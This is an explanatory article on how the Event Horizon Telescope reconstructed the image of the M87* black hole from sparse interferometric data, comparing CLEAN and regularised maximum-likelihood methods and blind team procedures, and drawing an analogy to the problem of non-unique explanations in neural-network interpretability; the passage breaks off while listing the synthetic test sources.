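# Checking results with independent analysis pipelines: the Event Horizon Telescope's imaging and its lessons for AI interpretability

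## Background: incomplete data and added assumptions

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio telescopes on several continents that record the same object at the same time, so that astronomers can combine the recordings into one image. In April 2017 it observed M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. Two years later the EHT collaboration published the first image, which showed a bright ring around a dark centre, with the ring brighter in the south. The ring is about 40 microarcseconds (µas, millionths of an arcsecond) across. In *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2024) compare objects of this apparent size to an orange on the Moon.

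The telescopes recorded a limited set of numbers rather than an image of a ring, and many images fit those numbers equally well. To choose one, the astronomers had to add assumptions about what the source could look like. Any feature in the image could therefore have come from M87* or from those assumptions.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, faces a similar problem, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the choice among them then rests on built-in preferences that researchers rarely check. The two fields have worked on this problem largely separately. Comparing them is an argument from analogy, and nobody has established that a check that works for black hole images also works for neural networks.

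An inverse problem is the task of working out what produced a set of measurements. It is ill-posed when the measurements do not determine a single answer. Mathematicians also call a problem ill-posed when a tiny error in the data can change the answer greatly. The telescope case is easier to follow in detail because its mathematics is explicit.

### What a pair of telescopes measures

Any picture can be reproduced by adding enough sets of smooth parallel stripes of different widths, directions and strengths. Each set of stripes is one Fourier component of the picture. Two telescopes looking at the same source measure one component. Each records the incoming radio wave, and a computer multiplies the two recordings and averages the product. The result is a complex number called the visibility. Its size (the amplitude) gives the strength of the stripes, and its angle (the phase) gives their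 sideways position.

Which stripes a pair measures depends on its baseline, the line joining the two telescopes as it would look from the source. A longer baseline picks out finer stripes, and turning the baseline turns the stripes. In symbols, if I(x, y) is the brightness of the sky at position (x, y), an error-free visibility is

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

where u and v are the two components of the baseline, in units of the observing wavelength. With V at every (u, v), an inverse Fourier transform would return the image and there would be nothing to argue about.

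The EHT measured V at relatively few points. N telescopes form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so they can measure at most that many visibilities at once. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) reports that seven stations observed M87*, which makes 21 pairs. But the seven stations were at only five sites, in Chile, Hawai'i, Arizona, Mexico and Spain. Chile and Hawai'i had two stations each, close enough together that their baselines to any third telescope nearly coincided. Five sites make ten pairs, so at any moment the array sampled the fine structure of the source at no more than ten distinct points.

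The Earth's rotation lets the array sample more Fourier components without adding telescopes. As the planet turns, each baseline changes length and direction as seen from M87*, so its (u, v) point traces part of an ellipse. Each new scan, a recording of four to seven minutes, adds components along that path. The array recorded 18 scans on 5 April, 25 on 6 April, 7 on 10 April and 22 on 11 April. With ten site pairs, that gives at most 250 samples on 6 April, the best night, and 70 on 10 April.

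The finest stripes set the resolution. The observing wavelength was 1.3 mm and the longest baseline was about 10,700 km. Dividing the wavelength by the baseline gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians, or about 25 µas. The exact figure depends on how one defines resolution, and the collaboration uses about 20 µas. A 40 µas ring is therefore only two resolution elements wide, which is one reason to trust its finer details less than its existence.

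### Why many images fit

Suppose an image I matches every visibility that the array measured. Let Z be a pattern of light and dark whose Fourier components are zero at all the sampled points and nonzero only in the gaps. Because the Fourier transform is linear, I + Z has the same visibilities as I at the sampled points, so it fits the data equally well. The same is true of I plus any multiple of Z. There are infinitely many patterns like Z, and the measurements cannot exclude any of them. Noise allows even more images, because an image then only has to come close to the measured values.

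Assumptions rule out some of the possible answers. Those that favour some answers before anyone consults the data are called priors, and some of them are hard to object to. For example, brightness cannot be negative, which rules out many combinations of I and Z. Other priors need more justification, such as a preference for smooth pictures or a requirement that all the light fall inside a certain patch of sky, called the field of view.

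The choice of field of view limits the number of independent details in an image to at most about (field of view ÷ resolution)². With a resolution of 20 µas, a field 100 µas wide holds at most 25 independent details, while a field 1,000 µas wide holds up to 2,500. The number of pixels doesn't change this limit, because smaller pixels only draw the same details more finely. A narrow field makes the problem far more manageable, but if there is real light outside it, the method has to put that light somewhere inside. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration warns that a wrong restriction can create false structure.

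The array also could not locate some of the light. The shortest baseline between two sites, from Arizona to Mexico, measured stripes 139 to 166 µas apart. The next shorter baselines joined neighbouring telescopes at the same site and respond to structure on the scale of arcseconds. No baseline sampled the scales in between. On the arcsecond scale, the core of M87 has a brightness of about 1.2 janskys (the standard radio unit), but the collaboration estimated 0.66 for the compact source, with a plausible range from 0.56 to 0.82. So roughly a third to a half of the light comes from structure at those intermediate scales.

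### Station errors and the closure phase

So far we have assumed that the visibilities are perfect apart from noise, but real ones have other errors. Shifting water vapour above a telescope delays the incoming wave, which alters the phase of every visibility that involves that telescope. Amplitudes have errors too. The Mexican telescope, for instance, began observing M87 in the evening, when the day's heat was still warping its dish.

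Most of these errors have a useful property: they belong to a station and not to a pair. Write φ₁ for the phase error at telescope 1, Ψ₁₂ for the true phase on the baseline from 1 to 2, and ψ₁₂ for the phase that the pair measures. Leaving noise aside,

ψ₁₂ = Ψ₁₂ + φ₁ − φ₂

Now go round a triangle of telescopes and add up the three measured phases:

ψ₁₂ + ψ₂₃ + ψ₃₁ = Ψ₁₂ + Ψ₂₃ + Ψ₃₁ + (φ₁ − φ₂) + (φ₂ − φ₃) + (φ₃ − φ₁) = Ψ₁₂ + Ψ₂₃ + Ψ₃₁

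When the phases around a triangle of three telescopes are added, each station's phase error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If telescope 2 is off by 50 degrees, it lowers one phase by 50 degrees and raises the next by 50, and the sum doesn't change. This sum is the closure phase. With four telescopes, the ratio A₁₂A₃₄ / (A₁₃A₂₄) cancels each station's amplitude error in a similar way, and both the sum and the ratio are called closure quantities.

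Closure phases can give information about the source before anyone makes an image. On a triangle that includes both Chilean stations, the closure phase should be close to zero because two of the corners are almost in the same place, and the measurements confirmed this. On a larger triangle between Mexico, Hawai'i and Arizona, the closure phases changed between the first two nights and the last two. Station errors cancel in a closure phase, so the collaboration interprets the change as a change in M87* itself.

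Cancelling the station errors makes the data more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the information needed to determine the image. Seven stations form 21 pairs, each with its own phase, and 35 triangles, but only 15 of the triangles' closure phases are independent. Closure phases also stay the same when the whole image shifts, so they carry no information about its absolute position. Closure quantities are nonlinear functions of the visibilities, which makes the image harder to find. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which treats black hole imaging as one of several scientific inverse problems, notes that it can have more than one plausible solution.

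Doboszewski and Elder add a non-mathematical difficulty. No other array could repeat the observation, and no earlier image at this scale existed for comparison. An astronomer who doubted the ring could not check it with a different instrument, but could vary the analysis.

### What interpretability researchers measure and infer

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations, using many numerical settings that training has adjusted. When the network processes text, each component computes a list of numbers that later components take as input. These intermediate numbers are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, the main components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which rework the information at each position.

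Researchers can read all of these numbers as often as they like, unlike the missing visibilities of M87*, but they lack an account of what the numbers do. A raw activation is only limited evidence of this. If some number is high whenever the text mentions Paris, then information about Paris is present at that point, but the network may never use it.

A circuit is a bolder proposal. It is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from a small two-layer transformer. Given the sequence A B C A B, the transformer should continue with C. One attention head copies information about each item to the position after it, so the position holding C carries a trace of B. A second head, working at the final B, locates the position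 with that trace and raises the score for C as the next item. These two heads and the link between them are the proposed circuit, which is a claim about mechanism that can be wrong.

Larger networks have far more candidates. GPT-2 small, an old and modest language model that researchers still use widely, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections among its parts. The number of possible subsets of those connections has nearly ten thousand digits.

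To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. An ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative and measures the change in the output. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the usual replacements: zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its activation on some different input. The effect of ablating a set of components S on an input x is

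effect = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

where M is whatever score the researcher picked, often the gap between the network's scores for the right answer and a wrong one.

Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate the third kind of replacement on a network that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then on one of rain, and during the rain run they replaced one module's activation with its activation from the vacuum cleaner run. When they did this in the first module, the score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network's answer changed. Unlike reading activations, this swap supports a causal claim. But swapping the activation in the second or third module also changed the answer, so the experiment shows that each of the three can make the difference without identifying any one as the place where the answer arises. Ablation, by contrast,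 can make an important component look unimportant, because other pathways sometimes make up for its loss.

A faithfulness score applies the same kind of test to a whole circuit. In one common version, the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the behaviour survives:

sufficiency = average M with only the circuit intact ÷ average M for the full network

If the full network averages 4.0 on the chosen score and the circuit alone averages 3.2, the circuit scores 3.2/4.0 = 0.8. In the companion test, researchers remove the circuit and check that the behaviour breaks down. They often call a circuit faithful if it passes both tests, although Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. The circuit's score also depends partly on the researcher's choice of M and replacement values.

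A circuit can score perfectly without being the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found 85 different circuits in one tiny network, each of which reproduced its behaviour without error. These circuits are the counterpart of I and I + Z, though the match is not exact, because M87* had one true appearance, while a network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour.

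A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses a different question, namely what units to describe a network in. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long learned list. If h holds the strengths of the features and x̂ is the activation rebuilt from them, training minimises

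‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises a bad fit. The second adds up the feature strengths and so favours descriptions that use few features. It is a regulariser, a term that rewards a preferred property, and the researcher sets its weight λ. One of the EHT's two families of imaging methods minimises a sum of the same general form, with an image in place of the features. An SAE by itself supports only the claim that these activations can be rewritten in this compact way. Interventions are needed to support the further claim that the network computes with those features.

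Doboszewski and Elder describe the worry that the assumptions used to image M87* all but guarantee a ring with a dark centre. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain responses with a standard analysis. The equivalent test for neural networks is to run a complete pipeline, meaning the whole analysis from raw data to result with all its settings, on a network known to lack the mechanism in question. If the pipeline still finds the mechanism, that finding is a product of the analysis. Several popular methods, including SAEs, still return plausible explanations when the network's parameters are random.

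| | Imaging M87* | Explaining a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | Visibilities on the available baselines, and the closure quantities built from them | Activations on chosen inputs, and changes in output after ablations |
| Inferred | The brightness of the source at each point | A circuit or a set of features behind a behaviour |
| Assumed | No negative brightness, a limited field of view, preferences such as smoothness | That a few components or features are enough; the inputs, the replacement values and the score M |
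| Artefact | A ring that the method would also produce from data on a source without one | A circuit or feature that the method would also report in a network without the mechanism |

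## Choosing methods with different assumptions: CLEAN and regularised maximum likelihood

The EHT collaboration used two families of imaging methods, which have different rules for choosing among the images that fit the data. CLEAN, an algorithm that Högbom published in 1974, turns the visibilities into a flawed picture and then tries to remove the flaws. Regularised maximum likelihood (RML) starts with a trial image, calculates the visibilities that such a source would produce, and changes the image until they match the measured ones. CLEAN was the established choice and still is. In *To CLEAN or not to CLEAN*, Mueller (2025) calls it the de facto standard. RML was less common in radio astronomy, and EHT researchers developed much of it specifically for this telescope.

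### How CLEAN builds an image

CLEAN starts with an inverse Fourier transform of the visibilities, with zero filled in for every component that the array did not measure. Astronomers call the result the dirty image. Its flaws follow a known pattern. If the sky contained a single point of light, the dirty image would show a peak surrounded by ripples, called sidelobes, some of them negative. This picture of a single point is the dirty beam. An astronomer can calculate it exactly, because it depends only on which components the array sampled and how much weight each one gets. A sky with many points gives many overlapping copies of the dirty beam, each scaled by the brightness of its point. Leaving out noise,

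dirty image = true sky ∗ dirty beam

where ∗ is convolution, the operation of placing a scaled copy at every point and adding them all up.

CLEAN tries to undo this one point at a time. ATNF's *The Högbom CLEAN*, a guide from Australia's national radio astronomy facility, gives the core of the loop:

1. Find the pixel with the largest value, positive or negative, inside a region that the astronomer has marked out. This region is the window, or mask.
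2. Record a point source at that pixel, and subtract a copy of the dirty beam centred there. The copy is scaled to a fraction of the peak, usually 0.1 or less, which is called the loop gain.
3. Take what is left, the residual image, and go back to step 1.

The astronomer also has to decide when to stop. The EHT's script stopped when the recorded points added up to a preset total brightness or, in some runs, when further subtraction barely reduced the residual.

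CLEAN's main assumption is in step 2, where it treats all light as coming from points. *Towards an Astronomical Use of New-Generation Geodetic Observations* (2026) describes this as an implicit preference for sparse images, meaning ones with few bright points. CLEAN has no explicit formula for this preference. According to *Accelerating the CLEAN algorithm of radio interferometry with convex optimization* (2025), the regularisation comes from the algorithm itself and the user's choices, which makes it harder to inspect.

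CLEAN works badly on a source several times wider than the resolution. *The Behaviour of CLEAN*, from the Indian radio astronomy centre NCRA, explains why. Such a source has a broad, gentle peak in the dirty image. Subtracting a narrow beam from its middle leaves an upside-down copy of the beam's sidelobes, which creates new peaks where CLEAN then places more points. A low loop gain helps. The ring of M87* is about two resolution elements across, which is wider than a point but not an extreme case.

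The window is a second assumption, because CLEAN can't place light outside it. Nobody knows the extent of the source before making the image, and *SIFARI* (2026) notes that drawing the window may take substantial knowledge of the source.

### Self-calibration and the final blur

This recipe needs trustworthy phases, which the EHT did not have, and there is no way to Fourier-transform closure quantities directly into a dirty image. CLEAN gets around this with self-calibration. Write g₁ for the unknown error factor of telescope 1, a complex number that changes both amplitude and phase. The measured visibility on the pair 1 and 2 is then roughly

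V₁₂ ≈ g₁ g₂* 𝒱₁₂

where 𝒱₁₂ is the true visibility and the star marks the complex conjugate. The astronomer runs CLEAN for a while, treats the current model as if it were the true source, solves for the factors g that bring the data closest to it, corrects the data with them, and runs CLEAN again.

This is partly circular, but only within limits. The array's 21 simultaneous visibilities amount to 42 real numbers. The station factors can account for 13 of these (seven amplitudes and six relative phases). Self-calibration doesn't change the other 29, which are the independent closure quantities (15 phases and 14 amplitudes). Self-calibrating with a wrong model can therefore make the data match it more closely, but astronomers can still check the model against the closure quantities afterwards.

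The starting model can still matter. *Hybrid mapping of the Black Hole Shadow in M87* (2021) reports a test of CLEAN with self-calibration on the M87* data, using five starting models: a ring, a disk, a Gaussian (a round blur that fades smoothly from the middle), a point and a lopsided pair. The ring and the disk both led to a ring with a clear central dip. The disk result is more interesting because a disk has no hole that could carry over into the final image. But Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, cite the same study as evidence that the result is sensitive to the starting image.

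CLEAN produces a list of points, which isn't a realistic picture, so the astronomer blurs it with a Gaussian about as wide as the central peak of the dirty beam. For M87*, that peak was an ellipse of roughly 25 by 17 µas, but the collaboration used a circular Gaussian of 20 µas. Astronomers usually add the residual image back in, but the collaboration left it out to make the CLEAN images comparable with the RML ones.

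The blurred image no longer fits the measured amplitudes. The collaboration tested the fit on the unblurred points, so the picture readers see is not the model that matches the data. The blur also thickens the ring. The CLEAN images gave a width of about 28 µas and the RML images about 16 µas. With a 10 µas blur the widths agreed, which is good evidence that most of the difference came from the blurring.

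### How RML builds an image

RML represents the image as a grid of pixels and gives every possible image a score. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration writes the score, or objective function, as

J(I) = Σ α_D χ²_D(I) − Σ β_R S_R(I)

and the software searches for the image I with the lowest J. The first sum measures misfit, with one term for each type of data D. For N visibilities, for example,

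χ² = (1/2N) Σ |V̂ − V|² / σ²

where V̂ is the visibility that the trial image would produce, V is the measured one and σ is the expected noise. A value near 1 means that the image misses the data by about as much as noise would. The second sum contains the regularisers. Each S_R is higher for images with some preferred property, so subtracting it lowers the score of those images. The researcher chooses the weights α and β. If β is too large, the winning image has the preferred property but no longer fits the data.

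Because RML only calculates from image to data, it can use any quantity that can be calculated from an image, including closure phases and closure amplitudes. *Interferometric Imaging Directly with Closure Phases and Closure Amplitudes* (2018), which describes the eht-imaging software, was the first work to fit closure amplitudes directly in this way. This makes it possible to reconstruct an image from uncalibrated data.

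Using closure phases and amplitudes makes the search harder. Kuramochi, Akiyama and colleagues (2018), in *Superresolution Interferometric Imaging with Sparse Modeling Using Total Squared Variation*, point out that with ordinary visibilities and their regularisers the score has a single lowest point, which the search finds from any start. With closure phases and amplitudes the score can have several low points, and the software may settle in the wrong one, so the starting image becomes an assumption too. The eht-imaging software starts from a 40 µas Gaussian, which Lai and colleagues call a powerful prior on the size of the source. When they started it from Gaussians of 80 to 120 µas, the images contained phantom repetitions.

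The regularisers largely determine which image the method produces. Here are the four main ones, without the constants that keep their sizes comparable. Iᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and Δx and Δy are the differences in brightness between a pixel and its neighbours in the x and y directions.

| Regulariser | Formula for S | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | −Σ Iᵢ log(Iᵢ/Pᵢ) | Similarity to a chosen prior image P |
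| l1 | −Σ \|Iᵢ\| | Few bright pixels |
| Total variation (TV) | −Σ √(Δx² + Δy²) | Flat patches with sharp edges between them |
| Total squared variation (TSV) | −Σ (Δx² + Δy²) | Gradual changes everywhere |

TV and TSV are similar penalties, but they treat edges very differently. Take a row of pixels that rises from 0 to 10. If it rises in a single jump, the TV penalty is 10 and the TSV penalty is 100. If it rises in ten steps of 1, both penalties are 10. TV therefore penalises a sharp edge no more than a gentle slope, while TSV penalises the sharp edge much more.

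Kuramochi and colleagues introduced TSV because TV had given simulated black holes artificially hard edges and flat interiors. They tested both on three simulated images of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and l1 with TSV reproduced the images more accurately than CLEAN or l1 with TV. But the simulated sources were smooth clouds of gas, so the test supports using TSV on M87* only if M87* is also smooth.

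*Imaging the Schwarzschild-radius-scale Structure of M87 with the Event Horizon Telescope* (2017), which sets out the method behind the SMILI software, notes that the l1 term equals the total brightness when no pixel is negative. The term is therefore the same for any two images with the same total. It works by lowering the total, and faint pixels tend to reach zero first.

### A sky of four pixels

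A very small example shows how these rules give different answers from the same data. Imagine a sky of four pixels in a loop, so that the fourth is next to the first. An array has measured the total brightness, which is 4, and the first Fourier component, which is 2. It has not measured the second component. There is no noise. The measurements say

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄ = 4

(I₁ − I₃) − i(I₂ − I₄) = 2

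The imaginary part on the right is zero, so I₂ = I₄, and the real part gives I₁ − I₃ = 2. Call the third pixel c. Every image that fits then has the form

(2 + c, 1 − c, c, 1 − c)

and since brightness can't be negative, c lies between 0 and 1. The unmeasured component is I₁ − I₂ + I₃ − I₄ = 4c, so choosing c is the same thing as guessing the missing measurement.

**Smoothness.** The TSV penalty, the sum of squared differences round the loop, is 4 + 16c². It is lowest at c = 0, which gives the image (2, 1, 0, 1). The TV penalty is 4 for every c up to ½, so it doesn't favour any one of those values.

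**Entropy.** With a flat prior image, setting the derivative of the entropy to zero gives (1 − c)² = c(2 + c). The c² terms cancel, which leaves c = ¼. The image is (2.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75).

The image with the fewest bright pixels is (3, 0, 1, 0), where c = 1 and only two pixels are lit. Minimising the plain l1 norm can't single out this image, because the pixel values in every candidate add up to 4.

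CLEAN also ends up at c = 1. Filling in zero for the missing component gives a dirty image of (2, 1, 0, 1). The dirty beam for a point of brightness 1 in the first pixel is (¾, ¼, −¼, ¼). A loop gain of 1 keeps the numbers simple, because each step then removes the whole peak. The first pixel is the highest, and a point of brightness 8/3 accounts for it. Subtracting that point's beam leaves (0, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓). The third pixel, which was zero in the dirty image, is now the highest because subtracting the beam's negative sidelobe raised it. Removing a point of brightness 8/9 there leaves (2/9, 1/9, 0, 1/9), which is the original pattern at one-ninth of the strength. Each further round adds less light to the same two pixels, and their totals approach 3 and 1, as they also do with a loop gain of 0.1.

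If a mask excludes the third pixel, CLEAN has to fit the data with the other three, and it produces (2, 1, 0, 1), the smoothest image. The algorithm and the data are unchanged, so the mask alone moved the answer from one end of the range to the other.

The first pixel exceeds the third by exactly 2 for every value of c. The first pixel is also always the brightest if we adopt the prior that brightness can't be negative. Without that prior, c = −1 would be possible, giving (1, 2, −1, 2). Even with this prior, the third pixel's brightness can be anything from 0 to 1, and the choice of method determines which value is reported.

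The M87* images differed in a similar way. The centre of the ring was 40 to 50% as bright as the ring itself in the CLEAN images, 4 to 8% in those from eht-imaging and at most 0.02% in those from SMILI. Part of the difference came from the 20 µas blur, and the collaboration claimed only an upper limit on the central brightness. As expected, the CLEAN image also has larger visibilities than the other two on baselines longer than any the EHT had, because it is made of points, just as CLEAN's answer for the four pixels has the largest possible second component.

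### The three scripts

The collaboration implemented these methods in three automated scripts, each named after the software it uses. DIFMAP runs CLEAN, while eht-imaging and SMILI run RML. Where the table gives a range, the collaboration tried several values.

| | DIFMAP | eht-imaging | SMILI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data used | Visibilities from one frequency band, in 10-second averages | Both bands, averaged over each scan; closure quantities and amplitudes, later closure quantities and full visibilities | One band, averaged over each scan; the same sequence as eht-imaging |
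| Where light can go | Only inside a disk 40 to 100 µas across | A field 128 µas wide | A field 128 µas wide, with rising penalties away from the centre |
| Preferences | Point sources | Entropy, l1, TV, TSV | Weighted l1, TV, TSV |
| Starting point | The dirty image | A Gaussian of 40 to 60 µas | A Gaussian of 20 µas |
| Treatment of ALMA | Lower weight in self-calibration | Extra error of 0 to 5% on every visibility | Extra error of 0 or 1% on every visibility |

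DIFMAP has a hard mask, so CLEAN can place points freely but only inside the disk. SMILI has a soft mask. Its weighted l1 term divides the brightness of each pixel by that of a Gaussian prior image, which penalises light more the farther it is from the centre. With a Gaussian 40 µas wide, the penalty for a given brightness is twice as large 20 µas from the centre as at the centre, and 16 times as large 40 µas out. The script will still put light there if that improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty. The entropy term in eht-imaging compares the image with a Gaussian, which favours compactness less strongly.

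Both of these prior images are brightest in the middle. Taken alone, then, the entropy and soft-mask terms work against a dark centre.

ALMA needed special treatment because it was much more sensitive than the other stations. The larger of the two Chilean stations, it combined 37 dishes into the equivalent of one 73 metres across. Typical noise was 0.7 millijanskys on baselines to ALMA and 7 on the others. Fits usually weight data by 1/σ², so one ALMA measurement would count as much as a hundred others, and a small unmodelled error in it could distort the whole image. DIFMAP multiplies ALMA's weight in self-calibration by a factor between 0.01 and 1, while the RML scripts add a percentage of each visibility to its error in quadrature. For a visibility of 100 millijanskys, adding 1% raises the noise from 0.7 to about 1.2 on an ALMA baseline and hardly changes it elsewhere, so one ALMA measurement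 counts as much as about 34 others instead of 100.

The RML scripts rely less exclusively on closure quantities than is often assumed. Both alternate between imaging and self-calibration, as DIFMAP does, and both use full visibilities in the later rounds. Between rounds, eht-imaging also blurs its image by about 25 µas to help the search escape a poor local minimum.

SMILI and eht-imaging have more in common with each other than with DIFMAP, but they start from different images. If eht-imaging's 40 µas starting Gaussian had determined the size of the ring, SMILI's 20 µas starting image should have produced a different size, but SMILI's ring diameters were between 40 and 42 µas.

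### What the scripts have in common

The scripts that the collaboration ran on M87* share more than one assumption. Doboszewski and Elder write that the three algorithms share only one, the total brightness of the compact source, which may be true of the algorithms considered apart from those scripts.

The imaging methods all used calibrated data from a single processing chain, so a mistake in that chain would have affected every image. The EHT collaboration ran eht-imaging on closure quantities alone, which cancel calibration errors at individual stations. The ring had the same diameter and was brighter on the same side, so a station calibration error is an unlikely source of it, though this test can't rule out an error earlier in the chain. Errors specific to a pair of telescopes survive in closure quantities, but the collaboration estimated them at under 2 degrees in closure phase and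 under 4% in closure amplitude.

All three also confined the light to a small area because of the gap in the short baselines. The RML scripts used a field 128 µas wide, and DIFMAP used a disk of at most 100 µas. The collaboration argues that a bright, compact patch of light outside the area would have made the visibilities vary over time in a way that no image confined to the area could fit. This argument is good for bright patches but much weaker for faint, spread-out light. In tests on simulated data, none of the scripts recovered the faint jet that the collaboration had put in.

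DIFMAP used the compact brightness to decide when to stop, and the RML scripts used it as a target for the sum of the pixels. The collaboration tried values from 0.5 to 0.8 janskys in DIFMAP and from 0.4 to 0.8 janskys in the two RML scripts. The total for M87* was partly a choice, whereas the four-pixel array had measured its total exactly.

The two RML scripts share one more step. The Mexican telescope had the least reliable amplitudes, so before making any image both scripts corrected them by assuming that the source was a Gaussian 60 µas wide. The eht-imaging script assumed a brightness of 0.6 janskys and used only the baseline to Arizona. On a baseline that short, a ring and a Gaussian of similar overall size give nearly the same amplitude, so the step assumes very little about the source's shape beyond its size. Where two baselines passed through nearly the same point at different times,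 the collaboration could also estimate the amplitude by comparing them. Those estimates were between 0.35 and 0.41 janskys, and a 60 µas Gaussian predicts about 0.37 at the same points. The correction also leaves the closure quantities unchanged.

DIFMAP corrected the Mexican telescope's data with its own first CLEAN image instead of this Gaussian. But its mask, a disk limiting where CLEAN could put points, was not independent of earlier results. Four teams had already made images of M87* without seeing one another's work, and the collaboration used the structure common to those images to help place the disk. This roughly determined where CLEAN could put points, but it did not force a hole in the image, because the disk was solid and CLEAN could also put points in the middle.

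## Keeping teams blind and setting parameters on synthetic data

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration imaged M87* in two stages. In the first, four teams of experts chose every setting by hand and could not see one another's images. These early images guided DIFMAP's mask. In the second stage, the collaboration ran the three scripts with thousands of combinations of settings and kept the combinations that fitted the M87* data and also worked on simulated sources whose true appearance it knew.

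Both stages responded to a worry that astronomers would find a ring because they expected one. Theory had predicted a lopsided ring with a dark centre, and the people making the images had seen many simulated pictures of one. Ochigame, Skulberg and van Dongen (2026) add in *Coloring Black Holes* that the astronomers also had a recent failure in mind. The BICEP2 team had announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, but the signal turned out to come from cosmic dust.

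### Practice on hidden pictures

The collaboration began with practice runs, called imaging challenges, before the 2017 observations. Katie Bouman, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a website for them in 2016. Participants received synthetic data, the measurements the array would have made of a given picture, and had to reconstruct the picture without knowing what it was. Many of the pictures were simulated black holes, but one was a snowman. Judges, typically senior members of the collaboration, then guessed what the reconstructions showed.

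A participant who nudged every image towards a ring would have done well on the simulated black holes, but the snowman would have exposed the bias. The challenges also gave early warning of a weakness that the images of M87* later had. A judge thought the reconstructions of one simulated black hole were decent overall but worried that the exact distribution of light was "very algorithm-dependent".

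It is essential in this kind of test to hide the source image from the teams. *The ngEHT Analysis Challenges* (2022) describes a later series of tests for a planned successor to the array. Participants in the first round had the source models, so that round could compare methods but couldn't show whether people's expectations affected their images.

### The blind stage

For M87* the collaboration divided its imaging experts into four teams. Teams 1 and 2 focused on RML, while Teams 3 and 4 mainly used CLEAN. The teams could not discuss their images, or even which stations seemed to have poor data, because a shared decision to drop a station could have led all of them to the same mistake. Otherwise each team could prepare and analyse the data as it liked. They worked for seven weeks on an early release of the data from 11 April, the day with the most stable amplitude calibration.

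All four images showed a ring about 40 µas across and brighter in the south. They differed substantially in the ring's thickness and brightness, and in how the light varied around it. The table gives the brightness each team assumed for the compact source and how well its image fits the closure quantities (a misfit near 1 is good).

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
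| Method | RML | RML | CLEAN | CLEAN |
| Assumed compact brightness (janskys) | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Early data: misfit in closure phase / amplitude | 2.06 / 1.20 | 2.48 / 2.16 | 2.44 / 2.15 | 2.33 / 1.43 |
| Final data: misfit in closure phase / amplitude | 1.13 / 2.12 | 5.40 / 5.41 | 2.28 / 3.90 | 1.89 / 5.32 |
| Final data with 10% extra error | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 1.36 | 1.11 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.79 |

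The fits to the early data are similar, and none is very good. Most of the scores are worse on the final data, which the teams did not have when they made these images. The final data are averaged over whole scans, and this longer averaging reduces the noise, so a mismatch of the same size worsens the score more. The final scores also include the baselines between neighbouring telescopes, which Teams 2 to 4 had left out. All four images fit acceptably if the error estimates are increased by 10% of each visibility.

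The assumed brightnesses are more informative. Team 1 assumed more than twice the brightness that the others did, which explains part of the difference in ring brightness, and the 20 µas blur on the CLEAN images explains some of the rest. Team 1's value was above the collaboration's plausible range of 0.56 to 0.82 janskys, and the other three were below it. All four teams still got the ring, which is good evidence that the ring doesn't depend on assuming the right brightness. Team 1 also had the best fit to the final data, so a good fit doesn't prove that the assumed brightness was correct.

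### What blinding can and cannot prevent

Making an image by hand involves many small decisions, including when to stop. Hiding the teams' images from each other prevents one team's result from influencing another's decisions. If Team 1 had announced a ring in the second week, Team 3 might have kept adjusting its CLEAN windows until it had one too.

Keeping the teams blind to each other's work does not remove expectations they already shared. Doboszewski and Elder point out that people with similar training and careers may make similar choices without talking to each other. Every team knew that it was looking at M87* and what theory predicted. The collaboration could have gone further and secretly given one team synthetic data. Doboszewski and Elder think this might have wasted the team's time, since a trained astronomer can recognise signs of a ring in the visibility amplitudes before making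 any image. Those signs are encouraging evidence for the ring, but they also mean that the teams had a hint of the answer from the data as well as from theory.

Ochigame and colleagues explain that "blind" also has a stricter meaning in particle physics. In a blind analysis at the Large Hadron Collider, physicists commit to a method before they see its results. The EHT teams had full access to their data and could revise their methods as often as they liked while looking at their own images. According to Ochigame and colleagues, they could also see a number on the website for how similar their image was to the others. In principle, a team could have adjusted its settings until the number rose. According to the collaboration's own account, however, the teams submitted their images after the seven weeks, which would have given them less opportunity to do this.

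Blinding also can't catch a mistake in the calibrated data that all four teams shared. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the teams will agree. *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the four teams' results were ambiguous when the collaboration repeated the procedure on Sagittarius A*.

### Four sources with known shapes

The second stage replaced the experts' choices of settings with a search. This needed sources with known answers, and the collaboration made four:

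- a ring 44 µas in diameter
- a crescent, which is the same ring with its brightest side about 2.7 times as bright as its faintest
- a filled disk 70 µas in diameter
- a double source, with two round blobs 32 µas apart, one slightly brighter than the other

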